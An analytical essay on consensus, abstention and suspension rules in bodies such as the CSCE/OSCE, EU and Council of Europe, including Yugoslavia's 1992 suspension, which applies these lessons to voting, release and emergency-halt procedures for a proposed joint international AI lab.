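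A result is indivisible if no member can have it separately. Tariffs are an example in the EU, a customs union where goods that enter through one member's ports circulate in all the others. If the EU suspended its trade concessions to Israel, a member that disagreed couldn't keep the old tariffs. The Commission proposed the suspension in September 2025, and the Council could adopt it by qualified majority, but it had not done so by July 2026. Pirozzi argues that too few governments wanted it, which no abstention clause or voting rule can fix.

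Sanctions fall in between. Hungary let several packages pass in return for exemptions that preserved its access to Russian oil. The exemptions did roughly what an abstention would have done, but exempting one member weakens an embargo for everyone.

In the nine-member body from earlier, suppose that all members pay equal shares and that F stands aside from a monitoring mission. The other eight each pay 12.5% more, which they can probably manage. If three members stand aside, the remaining six each pay 50% more. If F alone normally pays 30% of the budget, the others' bills rise by about 43%, and F can stop the mission just by abstaining. A body that runs costly projects should therefore limit both the number of members who can stand aside and their combined share of contributions, and exceeding either limit should stop the decision. The EU's version stops a decision only when both limits are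 reached, so a decision could pass even if the members standing aside were to have paid for most of it.

The rules must also specify what F gets if the project succeeds. If F can use the results without paying, standing aside is the cheapest choice for every government, and each has a reason to claim an objection. The Peace Facility dealt with this by charging abstainers the same amount for something else. A body could also make F pay its missed share, with interest, before using what the others built. That works for a building or a set of computers, but it is harder for a joint AI lab, where a training run produces a single model.

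If the rules let members stand aside only from decisions that do not hurt them, F could claim that any decision hurt it, and somebody would have to judge the claim. Under Article 31(1), each government decides for itself whether a decision hurts it, by choosing between a declared abstention and a vote against. A drafter who wants to prevent members from voting against decisions on some subjects should list those subjects in advance, while no member knows which side of the next dispute it will be on.

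## Acting without the consent of the accused state

A government usually lets a decision pass if it can accept the result. A government accused of attacking a neighbour or persecuting its own citizens rarely can, and under consensus it can veto even a text that criticises it. In January 1992 the CSCE's foreign ministers agreed that in such cases the CSCE could act without the accused state's consent, a rule now known as consensus-minus-one. By July the CSCE had used it to exclude Yugoslavia, a founding member, from its meetings.

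The ministers had Yugoslavia in mind. The country was breaking apart in a war, and its delegation had long blocked texts about the war in the Committee of Senior Officials, the diplomats who ran the CSCE between ministers' meetings. *The Helsinki Process during the CSCE Chairmanship of the Czech and Slovak* (Augustín 2023), which draws on the CSCE's papers in Prague, traces the new rule to this deadlock. The ministers adopted the rule by consensus, so Yugoslavia must have let it pass. It could therefore not complain later that the others had imposed the rule without asking, though it could still object to how they used it.

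### Paragraph 16, phrase by phrase

The rule is paragraph 16 of the Prague Document, part of the CSCE's *Second Meeting of the Council* (1992). Nearly every phrase in its three sentences limits what the other states may do.

The paragraph's stated purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law by peaceful means. A state that hides tanks from arms inspectors also breaks a commitment, but it could argue that the ministers did not write the paragraph for arms control.

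Either the Council, made up of the foreign ministers, or the Committee of Senior Officials may act. The same document required the committee to meet at least every three months, so a crisis didn't have to wait for the ministers' yearly meeting. The committee no longer exists. The OSCE's 2006 rules of procedure keep paragraph 16 in force, in an annex of exceptions to consensus, but don't specify which body took over the committee's role. The Permanent Council is the natural candidate, though an accused state would have good reason to dispute that. The Permanent Council may also call special meetings about broken commitments and decide what to do, but the accused state can veto decisions made there.

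The other states may act "if necessary in the absence of the consent of the State concerned". The phrase refers to a single state, so every other state keeps its veto.

The violations must be "clear, gross and uncorrected", terms the ministers did not define. On a natural reading, "clear" is about the evidence, "gross" is about the scale, and "uncorrected" means that the state has had a chance to stop and hasn't taken it. The CSCE had no court or panel to apply this test. The states that choose the action also judge whether the violations meet it, so the wording matters less than it seems. All the other states must agree, however strong the evidence, and if they do, nobody can overrule their reading.

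The action can only be a political declaration or another political step that applies outside the accused state's territory. The other states can condemn its government or exclude it from meetings, but they can't send observers into its territory without its consent.

The last sentence keeps the CSCE's existing mechanisms in place, including one from 1991 for sending experts to investigate a state. Under paragraph 17, the CSCE's next long conference, which opened in Helsinki in March 1992, was to work out how to apply the rule. The committee used the rule before that conference ended.

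### Disagreement is not a violation

If state F, in the body of nine, refuses to approve the budget, it commits no violation, because consensus gives it the right to refuse. Only a lone-objector override would let the other eight adopt the budget anyway.

It is easy to confuse an objection with a broken commitment. In the 2003 US Senate debate that Michel quotes, Jack Reed wanted NATO to be able to suspend any country that "no longer supports the ideals of the alliance". His example was the refusal of some allies to support the United States in the build-up to the Iraq war. But France, Germany and Belgium had broken no promise. They had objected to a text, as the rules allowed. If members can treat an objection as a betrayal of the body's ideals, they can use the power to suspend to override it, and the objector also loses its seat. The rules should therefore list the commitments whose violation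 can lead to suspension, and members should agree on the list before anyone is accused.

### Yugoslavia loses its veto, then its seat

War spread to Bosnia in April 1992. On 12 May the Committee of Senior Officials, meeting in Helsinki, adopted a declaration condemning those responsible and criticising Belgrade for doing too little to end the violence. *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (Perry, 1998) quotes the operative passage, which repeats the words "clear, gross and uncorrected" and provides that, until 30 June, the CSCE would act on matters relating to the crisis without Yugoslavia's consent.

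The measure lasted seven weeks and covered only one subject, and Yugoslavia kept its seat and its veto on everything else. Its foreign ministry protested the same day in a statement that its chargé d'affaires sent to the UN Secretary-General (Djoric, 1992, *Letter dated 13 May 1992 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*). The ministry complained that some states were turning a forum for dialogue into one "for accusations and punishment". It also said that Yugoslavia could not accept the text and, because of paragraph 16, could not prevent its adoption.

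Belgrade's letter is the best evidence that the rule worked as the ministers intended, because a government opposed a text about its own conduct and the text passed anyway. The letter also shows how much the other states' vetoes still mattered. Belgrade described the text as a compromise after "long and arduous negotiations" and thanked the states that had resisted an attempt to exclude it. Apparently, some governments had wanted to suspend Yugoslavia in May and others had stopped them.

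The resistance did not last. On 30 May the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Yugoslavia, and Russia, historically close to Serbia, voted for them. In early July the committee used paragraph 16 again to bar Yugoslavia's representatives from the Helsinki summit and all other meetings until 14 October, when it would review the matter. The heads of state and government confirmed the suspension at the summit.

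According to Perry, Yugoslavia's delegation could not attend meetings or join debates, so it had no part in decisions. It still received every document, which let its diplomats follow what the others were doing, and it could circulate its own papers to the other delegations. They expected Yugoslavia to keep all its commitments and to go on paying its share of the budget, which was 0.55% from 1993.

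Simic's *The OSCE and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*, a chapter that largely sets out Belgrade's side, reports the main legal objection, that no CSCE document had provided for suspension. The defence is that excluding a state from meetings is a political step outside its territory, which paragraph 16 allows. That is reasonable, but the July decision stretches the text. Paragraph 16 lets the other states respond to violations without the accused state's consent. Once Yugoslavia was excluded, they no longer needed its consent for anything, including budgets and appointments unrelated to Bosnia. A drafter who wants to allow this should say so, and should also specify whether a suspended member still has a say over its own bill.

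### Once or twice, and on which day

Simic dates the suspension to 8 July and Perry to 10 July, but the CSCE's own records point to 7 July. The committee took the decision at its thirteenth meeting, which ran from 29 June to 7 July. The OSCE's *Journal No. 2 of the 15th CSO Meeting, Prague*, from that August, refers to a decision of 7 July on the former Yugoslavia.

The other dates can also be explained. The Helsinki conference held its closing plenary on 8 July, and the CSCE's *22ème séance plénière (publique)* (1992) records no decision on Yugoslavia. It does show that another committee met from 2:45 to 3:15 that morning. Delegates were evidently working through the night, so some may have dated a late decision to the next day. The summit's journal, which Augustín consulted, dates the leaders' confirmation to 10 July.

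The CSCE has used the rule against one state, in at least two decisions. The OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* calls the suspension the only use, and *The Consensus Rule* also counts one. But the May declaration relied on the same paragraph eight weeks before the suspension, and both Augustín and Perry treat the declaration as the first use.

Simic's higher count includes another declaration, of 20 May, and the decisions that admitted Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia to the CSCE without Yugoslavia's agreement. The admissions are doubtful examples, because letting in a new state is not a response to a violation. When the ministers made Slovenia and Croatia observers in January, their published conclusions did not mention paragraph 16.

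### Renewals and the way back

Under the May declaration, Yugoslavia would have regained its full veto on 1 July if the other states had done nothing. The July decision set a review for October, and the states renewed the suspension several times. But by the late 1990s, the suspension continued unless the states acted to end it. Simic describes it as prolonging itself automatically, and Perry lists doing nothing as one of the OSCE's options in 1998, which would have left Yugoslavia's chair empty.

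Whether a suspension ends or continues by default determines which single state can control it. If it lapses unless the others renew it, one friend of the accused state can end it by refusing, but if it lasts until the others agree to lift it, one enemy can keep it in place indefinitely. By 1998 Russia favoured bringing Belgrade back but could not do so alone. Simic expected that any full member could block the return, and thought that Albania and the former Yugoslav republics might want to.

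A rule could avoid both outcomes by setting a test for return in advance and letting someone outside the dispute check whether it has been met. The July decision referred only in general terms to the commitments Belgrade had to keep. The states later settled on one concrete condition, that Belgrade let the CSCE's observer missions back into the country, and Belgrade replied that it would do so once it had its seat. In August 1998 it offered to readmit the missions at the same time as it took its seat. The OSCE refused and added that Yugoslavia would have to apply as a new member, because the other former republics did not accept that it had inherited the old country's place.

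According to the OSCE, Yugoslavia rejoined on 7 November 2000, a month after Slobodan Milošević fell from power. Its suspension had lasted more than eight years.

### Did the empty chair change anything?

The suspension achieved its narrowest aim, which was to stop Belgrade from vetoing CSCE texts about the war or the missions that dealt with it. It is much less certain whether the suspension changed anything on the ground, and OSCE states were still arguing about that in 1998, during the conflict in Kosovo.

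Perry describes the arguments on both sides. Supporters of the suspension were mainly concerned with credibility. Belgrade was still violating its commitments, so letting it return without any change in behaviour would signal to every other state that the commitments were optional. It would also give Belgrade back its veto just as the OSCE was trying to act in Kosovo. Opponents replied that delegates in Vienna were criticising Yugoslavia in its absence, when a Yugoslav ambassador would at least have had to listen and answer.

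The opponents' strongest evidence is that the CSCE lost its observers in Yugoslavia. In September 1992 it sent its first long-term missions to three regions of the country, Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina, where their work included collecting information on human rights violations. Belgrade signed an agreement on the missions in October but refused to extend it when it expired the following summer. According to Simic, Belgrade refused because the other states had not lifted the suspension. The OSCE dates the withdrawal to July 1993, about five years before full-scale fighting began in Kosovo. Belgrade might have expelled the observers anyway, since independent witnesses were inconvenient, but the suspension gave it a reason it could defend publicly.

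The events of October 1998 weaken this argument a little, because they show that a government can let observers in without having a seat if the pressure is strong enough. Under threat of NATO air strikes, Milošević accepted 2,000 unarmed OSCE verifiers in Kosovo, even though the agreement did not settle Yugoslavia's status in the organisation.

There is little evidence that the suspension itself influenced Belgrade. The war in Bosnia went on for more than three years after it. Yugoslavia was also under UN sanctions, which hurt far more than losing a place at a conference, so nobody can separate the suspension's effect from that of other pressures. Perry found no specific effect of the suspension alone on Yugoslavia's relations with other organisations. Removing an accused state's veto probably helps the others to act, but it seems a weak way to make the accused behave better.

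### Sending two states to conciliation

In Stockholm in December 1992, the ministers added a rule for disputes between two states. If the two have not settled their dispute within a reasonable time, the Council or the Committee of Senior Officials may direct them to seek conciliation, in which an outsider hears both sides and proposes a solution. The two states may speak in the discussion but take no part in the decision, so some lawyers call the rule consensus-minus-two. The 2006 rules of procedure list it beside paragraph 16 among the exceptions to consensus.

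Unlike paragraph 16, it doesn't require a finding that either state did something wrong. That should make it easier for the other states to agree, because sending two neighbours to a conciliator isn't a punishment. The consequences are also mild, since neither state has to accept the conciliator's proposal.

But the ministers included a broad exception. The others may not direct the two to conciliation if either of them considers that the dispute concerns its territorial integrity, its national defence or its title to land. Those are the disputes most likely to lead to war. Each party judges for itself whether the exception applies, and a government that doesn't want a conciliator can describe almost any serious quarrel in those terms, so each party in effect still has a veto. The states have never used the rule.

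### One friend is enough

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that every member except the accused independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a text condemning the accused state. Without that state's veto, 66% of such texts would pass in a body of nine (0.95⁸), but fewer than 6% would pass in a body of 57 (0.95⁵⁶). For a text to have at least an even chance of passing, each other member's chance of objecting could be no higher than about 8.3% in the body of nine and 1.2% in the body of 57.

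These numbers overstate how well consensus-minus-one works in small bodies, because ties between states aren't random. If F has a military alliance with one of the other eight, or supplies most of its gas, the chance that this member objects may be close to 100%, and the rule then has no effect. A drafter should consider who would protect whom among the actual members.

The Yugoslav case was unusual because no state protected Belgrade in the end. The Soviet Union had collapsed half a year earlier, the new Russian government wanted good relations with the West, and several of the participating states had just broken away from Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union. The other states kept their vetoes. In the same period, Greece kept Macedonia out of the CSCE by objecting, while Yugoslavia's disapproval did not keep Bosnia out.

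### Russia and Belarus

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from the territory of Belarus. This was a clear and gross violation of the commitment not to change borders by force, and Russia has not corrected it. But the other states have not used paragraph 16, because Russia and Belarus would each object to any action against the other.

The other states could have accused Russia and Belarus in a single decision, arguing that each was a "State concerned". The accusation against Belarus would have been plausible because it had lent its territory for the attack. But the wording is singular, and a third government could also have objected. The day after the invasion, Armenia voted against suspending Russia from the Council of Europe, and the same objection at the OSCE would have been enough to block the decision. Some governments that condemned Russia would probably have hesitated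 too, since the OSCE is one of the few places where Russian, Ukrainian and American diplomats still meet.

Meanwhile Russia kept its veto over the running of the organisation, which it had begun to use before the invasion. According to Friesendorf, Russia refused in 2021 to extend an OSCE observer mission at two checkpoints on its border with Ukraine. After the invasion it refused to renew the OSCE's much larger monitoring mission inside Ukraine, whose mandate ran out on 31 March 2022. A second office in Kyiv, which ran reform projects, had to close that June because Russia refused to renew its mandate too. Both mandates expired by default, so Russia could end them without persuading any other state.

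The OSCE's budget has a softer default. If the states don't agree on a new budget, the financial rules let the organisation keep spending each month at the level of the last approved one. In 2021 the states took until August to agree, which Friesendorf calls a negative record, and they agreed on no budget at all for 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. The limit stayed at its 2021 level while prices in Austria, where the OSCE has its headquarters, rose by about a fifth over the next three years, so the organisation shrank without any state voting for a cut. In 1992, by contrast, Ukraine told the CSCE that its 1.75% share of the costs was too high for a country in crisis, but accepted it so as not to hold up consensus.

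Appointments have no such protection. Estonia was due to chair the OSCE in 2024, but Russia refused to accept it. A month before the year began, the ministers settled on Malta, one of the few EU members outside NATO. They also extended the terms of the four most senior officials by only nine months, instead of the usual three years. Those terms ran out in September 2024, and the states did not fill the posts until December.

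Paragraph 16 couldn't have solved these problems directly, because a state that refuses to approve a budget or a candidate breaks no commitment. Other states have also withheld approval. In July 2020, Azerbaijan, Tajikistan and Turkey objected to two of the four officials, which led other governments to object in turn, and all four posts stayed empty until December. The other states could have ended Russia's obstruction only by suspending it entirely, as they did with Yugoslavia, and Belarus would have had to agree.

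The chairs and other governments have worked around the missing consent. Under OSCE rules, the chair can hold a conference without a decision by the states, as long as it isn't called an "OSCE meeting". Since 2022, the chairs have used this rule to hold conferences in place of the yearly human rights conference in Warsaw, which Russia had blocked. Some governments have also funded a new programme in Ukraine through voluntary contributions. These methods keep the work going, but they depend on donors, and states can't use them to adopt a budget or appoint a Secretary General.

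### Consent given in advance

The OSCE's most useful tool against Russia since 2022 has been the Moscow Mechanism, which can be used without a collective decision. In October 1991 the CSCE states adopted it as a procedure for sending up to three independent experts to examine human rights in a member state. The state can invite the experts itself, or the Permanent Council can decide to send them. If neither happens, ten states that see a particularly serious threat can appoint an expert on their own, and neither the state under examination nor its allies can veto this.

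The OSCE's *Mechanisms and procedures* describes all of these tools as working without consensus. Erika Schlager argues in *The Consensus Rule* that the Moscow Mechanism is still consensual, because every state accepted it in 1991 or when it joined, and thereby consented to any later mission. Each government gave that consent once, in general terms, before it knew which states would be examined.

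Seventeen states invoked the mechanism in 2020 over the repression that followed the presidential election in Belarus. Ukraine invoked it in March 2022 with the support of 45 other states, and within weeks three law professors reported that Russian forces showed clear patterns of breaking the laws of war. That July, 38 states used it to have an expert examine repression inside Russia. Later reports covered Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken away, civilians it had detained and its treatment of prisoners of war.

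The mechanism produces, within weeks, a report that the accused government cannot prevent or edit. It cannot make that government admit the experts. Belarus did not cooperate in 2020 and Russia did not in 2022, so the experts relied on published material and on interviews outside the country. The report also cannot suspend or punish anyone. Paragraph 16 allows stronger measures, but none have been taken under it since 1992.

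The CSCE used the same technique to admit new members. When ten former Soviet republics joined in January 1992, each sent a letter in standard wording, which the CSCE annexed to its conclusions. In the letter, each state promised to agree to the admission of every other state on former Soviet territory. Before joining, Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, had thus given up the chance to veto each other's admission.

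### Suspension by vote

Other European bodies require different majorities to act against a member. The table shows how many other members the accused state needs on its side to block action, first in the real body and then in a nine-member body with the same rule.

| Rule | Who has to agree | Friends needed in the real body | Friends needed in a body of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSCE, paragraph 16 | Everyone except the accused | 1 of 56 | 1 |
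| OSCE, "approximate consensus", proposed in 1994 | 90% of the members, paying 90% of the budget | 5 of 56, or fewer if they pay a lot | None |
| EU, Article 7, finding a risk of a breach | Four fifths of the members, leaving out the accused | 6 of 26 | 2 |
| EU, Article 7, finding a breach | Everyone except the accused; abstentions don't block | 1 of 26 | 1 |
| Council of Europe, suspension | Two thirds of the votes cast | 15 of 46, if all vote | 3 |

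Approximate consensus would have defeated the pact between Russia and Belarus. Even with Armenia, they make up only about 5% of the membership and pay less than a tenth of the budget. But the proposal did not require a violation. It would have let a large body override a few objectors on any subject, which is probably one reason the states never adopted it. It would not help at all in a body of nine, as the first section explained.

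**The European Union.** Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, the Council can find by a four-fifths majority that there is a clear risk of a member seriously breaching the EU's basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law. This finding is only a warning. A member can lose its vote in the Council only if the leaders of all the other members agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. The Council can then choose the penalty by qualified majority.

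The European Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to veto penalties against the other, which protected both. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele had suggested in 2016 that the EU should take both cases together, so that neither government could vote on the other's case. The other governments never tried this, and it is doubtful whether the treaty allows it. Poland's case ended in 2024 under a new government. By then Hungary had another protector in Robert Fico, the prime minister of Slovakia.

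The EU made more progress by withholding money than by using Article 7. A 2020 regulation lets a qualified majority withhold EU funds when rule-of-law breaches threaten the budget, and in December 2022 the Council froze about 6.3 billion euros meant for Hungary. Poland's vote alone could not prevent it. The freeze was narrower than a suspension of voting rights, but it penalized Hungary, which the threat of suspension never came close to doing.

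**The Council of Europe**, which is separate from the EU and had 47 members in early 2022, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. Its founding statute lets the Committee of Ministers suspend a member that seriously violates the organisation's principles, by two thirds of the votes cast. The committee suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, one day after Russia invaded Ukraine. Armenia voted against the suspension, which would have blocked it under consensus-minus-one but not under the two-thirds rule. On 16 March the committee ended Russia's membership, a day after Russia announced it was leaving.

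Russia's quick expulsion from the Council of Europe hurt ordinary Russians, because the European Court of Human Rights can no longer hear complaints about anything Russia has done since 16 September 2022. The Council had tried a milder sanction in 2014, when its parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's votes over the annexation of Crimea. Russia stayed away, stopped paying its contributions in 2017 and got its votes back in 2019, while still holding Crimea. Perry's account of Yugoslavia's dues suggests that a body can expect a suspended member to keep paying, but a large contributor can withhold its money to put pressure on the body.

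The North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave NATO but contains no way to suspend or expel one. Michel recalls that before the 2004 enlargement, American officials worried that Vladimír Mečiar, an authoritarian former prime minister, might return to power in Slovakia after it joined, and that a single government of that kind could paralyse the alliance. This worry led the US Senate to request talks on suspending members in 2003.

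Lawyers sometimes point to Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties as a substitute. It lets the other parties suspend a treaty with a state that has committed a material breach, if they agree unanimously. This is also a consensus-minus-one rule, so one friendly ally could block the suspension. NATO could add its own suspension rule, but every ally would have to consent, including any government that expected to be the first target.

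## Which decisions of a joint AI lab suit which procedure

Unlike the NATO allies, the founders of a joint AI lab can still write a suspension rule and their other decision rules before anyone knows who will object to what. Researchers have proposed several ways for governments to run advanced AI projects together or to restrict them. None of the four proposals discussed here lets a text pass through members' silence or takes away an accused member's vote.

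### Who could decide and who could block

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed voting rules. Forethought, a research organisation, calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The plan's nine founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

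Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Forethought's proposal would reserve 10% for all countries that keep to the project's limits on training, and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which is six of the nine. They include:

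- the alignment targets, meaning the values and limits that the lab trains a model to follow;
- the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- deployment.

The start of a training run is not on the list. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that allies would get meaningful influence over a few decisions, and the United States would make the day-to-day ones.

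The United States could also block any major decision, because everyone else together has at most 48%. Any four founders together could block one too, but a single ally could not. All the non-founders together would hold 33%, just short of the share needed to block.

These figures assume that every share counts, which the plan leaves open. On that assumption, the United States and all eight other founders together hold 67%, barely over two thirds, so if an ally with an average stake refused, the rest would need votes from non-founders. But if only shares that have an owner and carry votes count, and the reserved 10% carries none, the United States starts with 52 of 67 points, or 78%, and passes the two-thirds test alone. Only the founders' test would then restrain it, and the draft treaty text at the end of the plan omits that test. Under that text, the United States could make every major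 decision alone, including amending the treaty, until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. Forethought probably didn't intend this, since it wants "meaningful constraints on US power" and presents the plan as work in progress.

The original Intelsat guarded against this more carefully. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its interim rules of 1964, under which the United States had 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members were deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan held 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice,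 members made most decisions unanimously.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives allies no formal votes in a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. He considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contributions, but each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to decide after notifying or consulting its partners, who could raise concerns or leave. Threatening to leave gives some allies more influence than others. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that advanced chip factories depend on, while a country that contributes only money is easier to replace.

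Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, bases his model on a company rather than a treaty. Investors around the world, including rival governments, could buy shares, and in his example a share carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes depending on its class. The host government, probably the United States, could stop the company from deploying a product or developing more advanced models. Other governments could regulate its products at home and vote any shares they owned. Bostrom also wants the host to promise not to force foreign shareholders to sell, which is nearly the opposite of an exclusion rule.

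### What happens when time runs out

The clearest time limits come from a plan to stop AI development rather than share it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty against building AI far more capable than humans. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and any Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

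If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change certain limits, including the cap on how much computation a training run may use. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection. It would have 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern about its conduct and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for such an explanation, and Scher and colleagues shortened the period because digital developments spread quickly.

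The short deadlines matter less than they seem to because the Council approves these inspections by consensus, so China or the United States, if accused, could veto an inspection of its own sites. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve a large training run in writing before it started, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. But either government could veto the pause to keep its own run going.

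The 30-day limit is reasonable for a number in an annex, because the old cap returns if the Council doesn't act. If a lab copied the rule for emergency halts, the default would be much worse. A dangerous model could start running again on day 31 because a government hadn't answered.

Forethought's plan includes a faster way to shut the project down. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for its data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the project has built AGI. The plan doesn't specify whether one founder could use a switch alone or who could turn the machines back on. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the nine founders, so that nobody could read them unless six agreed.

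### Sorting the lab's decisions

The governments behind the new European lab will need rules for making its decisions. A drafter can sort these decisions by how much would be lost by waiting, whether the lab can undo the decision, and whether one member could bear most of the harm.

| Decision | Cost of waiting a week | Can the lab undo it? | Could one member bear most of the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
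| Routine compute allocation | Some idle machines | Yes, in the next allocation | Yes, if its projects lose their share |
| Starting a large training run | Idle machines, unless members decide early | Partly; it can stop the run but not recover the money | Rarely |
| Letting staff use a new model | Slower research | Mostly | Rarely |
| Releasing a model to outside users | Lost income | Partly; it can withdraw access but not repair the damage | Yes, for example if attackers use the model against its networks |
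| Sharing a model's weights | Usually little | No | Yes, for the same reason |
| Emergency halt | Possibly very large within minutes | Yes | Yes, if its public services rely on the model |
| Ending a halt | Idle machines and lost service | Only if the next halt comes in time | Sometimes |
| Suspending a member's access | Large if the member is leaking weights | Mostly | Yes, the accused |

No single procedure suits every decision in the table. For example, routine allocation and sharing model weights can both wait a week, but a mistake in sharing weights is permanent, while an allocation mistake lasts a month.

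### What silence should mean

A lab should let silence count as approval only for decisions it can undo. If nobody answers, it should default to the option that is easier to reverse. For example, it should hold back a model's weights by default, because it can still release them later but can't recall them once people have copied them.

Bostrom describes a technical system in which silence means stop. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while messages arrived from at least N countries. The data centres would therefore stop if M − N + 1 countries stopped sending messages. With nine countries and N = 4, six would have to stop, which matches the two-thirds combination in his example. With N = 9, one would be enough. Bostrom wants the system to protect foreign investors if the United States tried to seize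 the company, but it would also stop a lab whose owners had lost contact with it.

Such a system can also stop a lab by accident. If each of nine governments independently missed one message in ten, a lab that needed messages from all nine would be down about 61% of the time, while a lab that needed six would be down less than 1% of the time. Governments could automate the messages, which would prevent most accidental stops, but a message would no longer prove that any official was paying attention.

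Stopping a released model can itself hurt people if hospitals or power companies depend on it. The lab should therefore keep an older, well-tested model ready to take over.

A drafter also has to decide how many members it takes to block a decision, which is separate from what silence means. For example, the rules can require explicit yes votes for a release without requiring all nine members to vote yes.

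### A procedure for each decision

The panel in this table is a standing group of technical experts appointed by the nine members. The experts should serve until their successors take office, so that no government can disable the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

| Decision | Procedure | If nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine compute allocation | Silence procedure, three working days; two objections lead to a majority vote | The allocation takes effect |
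| Starting a large training run | Silence procedure, ten working days, with at least five explicit yeses; a lone objection delays the run by up to 30 days | The run doesn't start |
| Letting staff use a new model | Panel review, then a silence procedure of five working days | Staff may use it |
| Releasing a model to outside users | Panel review, then six explicit yeses | The model stays inside the lab |
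| Sharing a model's weights | Nine explicit yeses | The weights stay where they are |
| Emergency halt | No vote; an automatic monitor, the shift leader, the director or any one member can order it | The model stays off |
| Ending a halt | The director, if the panel finds no fault; otherwise the panel's clearance and five explicit yeses | The model stays off |
| Suspending a member's access | Security staff cut it at once for 30 days; an extension needs seven of the other eight members | Access returns after 30 days |

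**Routine compute allocation** is the decision best suited to an ordinary silence procedure, because the lab makes it often and can correct a mistake the next month. A single objection shouldn't stop an allocation, because F could then trade its consent for favours every month. But F needs protection from the other eight members, who might give its projects too little machine time. A guaranteed minimum share for each member would protect F without giving it a veto.

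**A large training run** can go through a silence procedure without leaving expensive chips idle, because the lab plans such runs months ahead and the silence period can end while the previous run is still using the machines. An alternative is to require explicit approval from every member. Belfield's proposals for controlling chips describe hardware that would start a frontier run only after all parties had approved it cryptographically, which he compares to distributing a veto. Two governments might manage that, as in the draft treaty, but with nine, one slow ministry could hold up every run. Five explicit approvals are enough to show that members have read the proposal.

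If F alone objects, the panel examines the objection, and after at most 30 days F can block the run only if another member also objects. Intelsat's 60-day rule is a precedent for an approval threshold that falls over time. A government that objected alone would lose even if it were right, but only after experts had examined its reasons. Any member could still order a halt if the run went wrong.

**Staff use** of a model deserves attention because a model that helps write the lab's code can do damage even if it is never released. Staff access is still easier to withdraw than a public release, because the lab knows every user. An objection during the silence period should send the question back to the panel once, and then the director decides. A member that still objects can stand aside and bar its own officials and seconded staff from using the model.

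**Outside release** through the lab's own servers is partly reversible, because the lab can cut off users but can't undo attacks they have already carried out. A threshold of six yes votes would match the share of founders that Forethought proposes. F could refuse to let the lab sell the model in its territory, but someone abroad could still use the model against F's networks. F should therefore have the right to make the panel test a specific danger before members vote.

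**Sharing weights**, whether with the public, a company or one of the nine governments, should be the only decision that requires every member to say yes. Anyone who receives a copy can run it without the lab's safeguards and beyond the reach of a halt order. Unanimity normally encourages members to block decisions to win concessions elsewhere, but F's veto would give it little leverage here because the lab could still offer the model through its own servers. Few proposals to share weights would pass, which is acceptable because a mistaken release can't be undone.

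### Halts and reviews that fit no diplomatic deadline

An emergency halt can't wait for any of the procedures that governments use. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The UN General Assembly's silence period, by comparison, lasts 72 hours. Model output also stops if OpenAI's system itself goes down, and the owners of a joint lab should choose the same default.

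The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the model. If that person must first consult nine ministries, the system's speed is wasted. The governments therefore have to decide beforehand who may order a halt, as the NATO Council did in 1999 when it let Solana suspend the air strikes. OpenAI also has an easier task than a joint lab would, because it has one chain of command and its system covers research. A joint lab would need a separate switch for models already in public use and a way to reach data centres in several countries.

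Bostrom makes a broader case for delegation by comparing fast AI development to a military campaign, which field commanders have to run on their own judgment because nobody can write regulations quickly enough. He adds that the outcome then depends heavily on the values and competence of a few people. His argument is a good reason to let many people stop a model, since a wrong stop usually does little harm, but it gives little support for letting one person restart a model.

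Reviews before release don't fit a fixed deadline either, because nobody knows beforehand what the testers will find. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out different safeguards for each stage. Researchers first keep a new model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. For staff use, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and for outside release it adds protection against large-scale misuse. The model must pass a review before each new stage. A joint lab could use the same stages, but should start the silence period or the vote only after the panel finishes its review. Otherwise, governments will be judging an unfinished document, and the panel will be under pressure to finish by the deadline.

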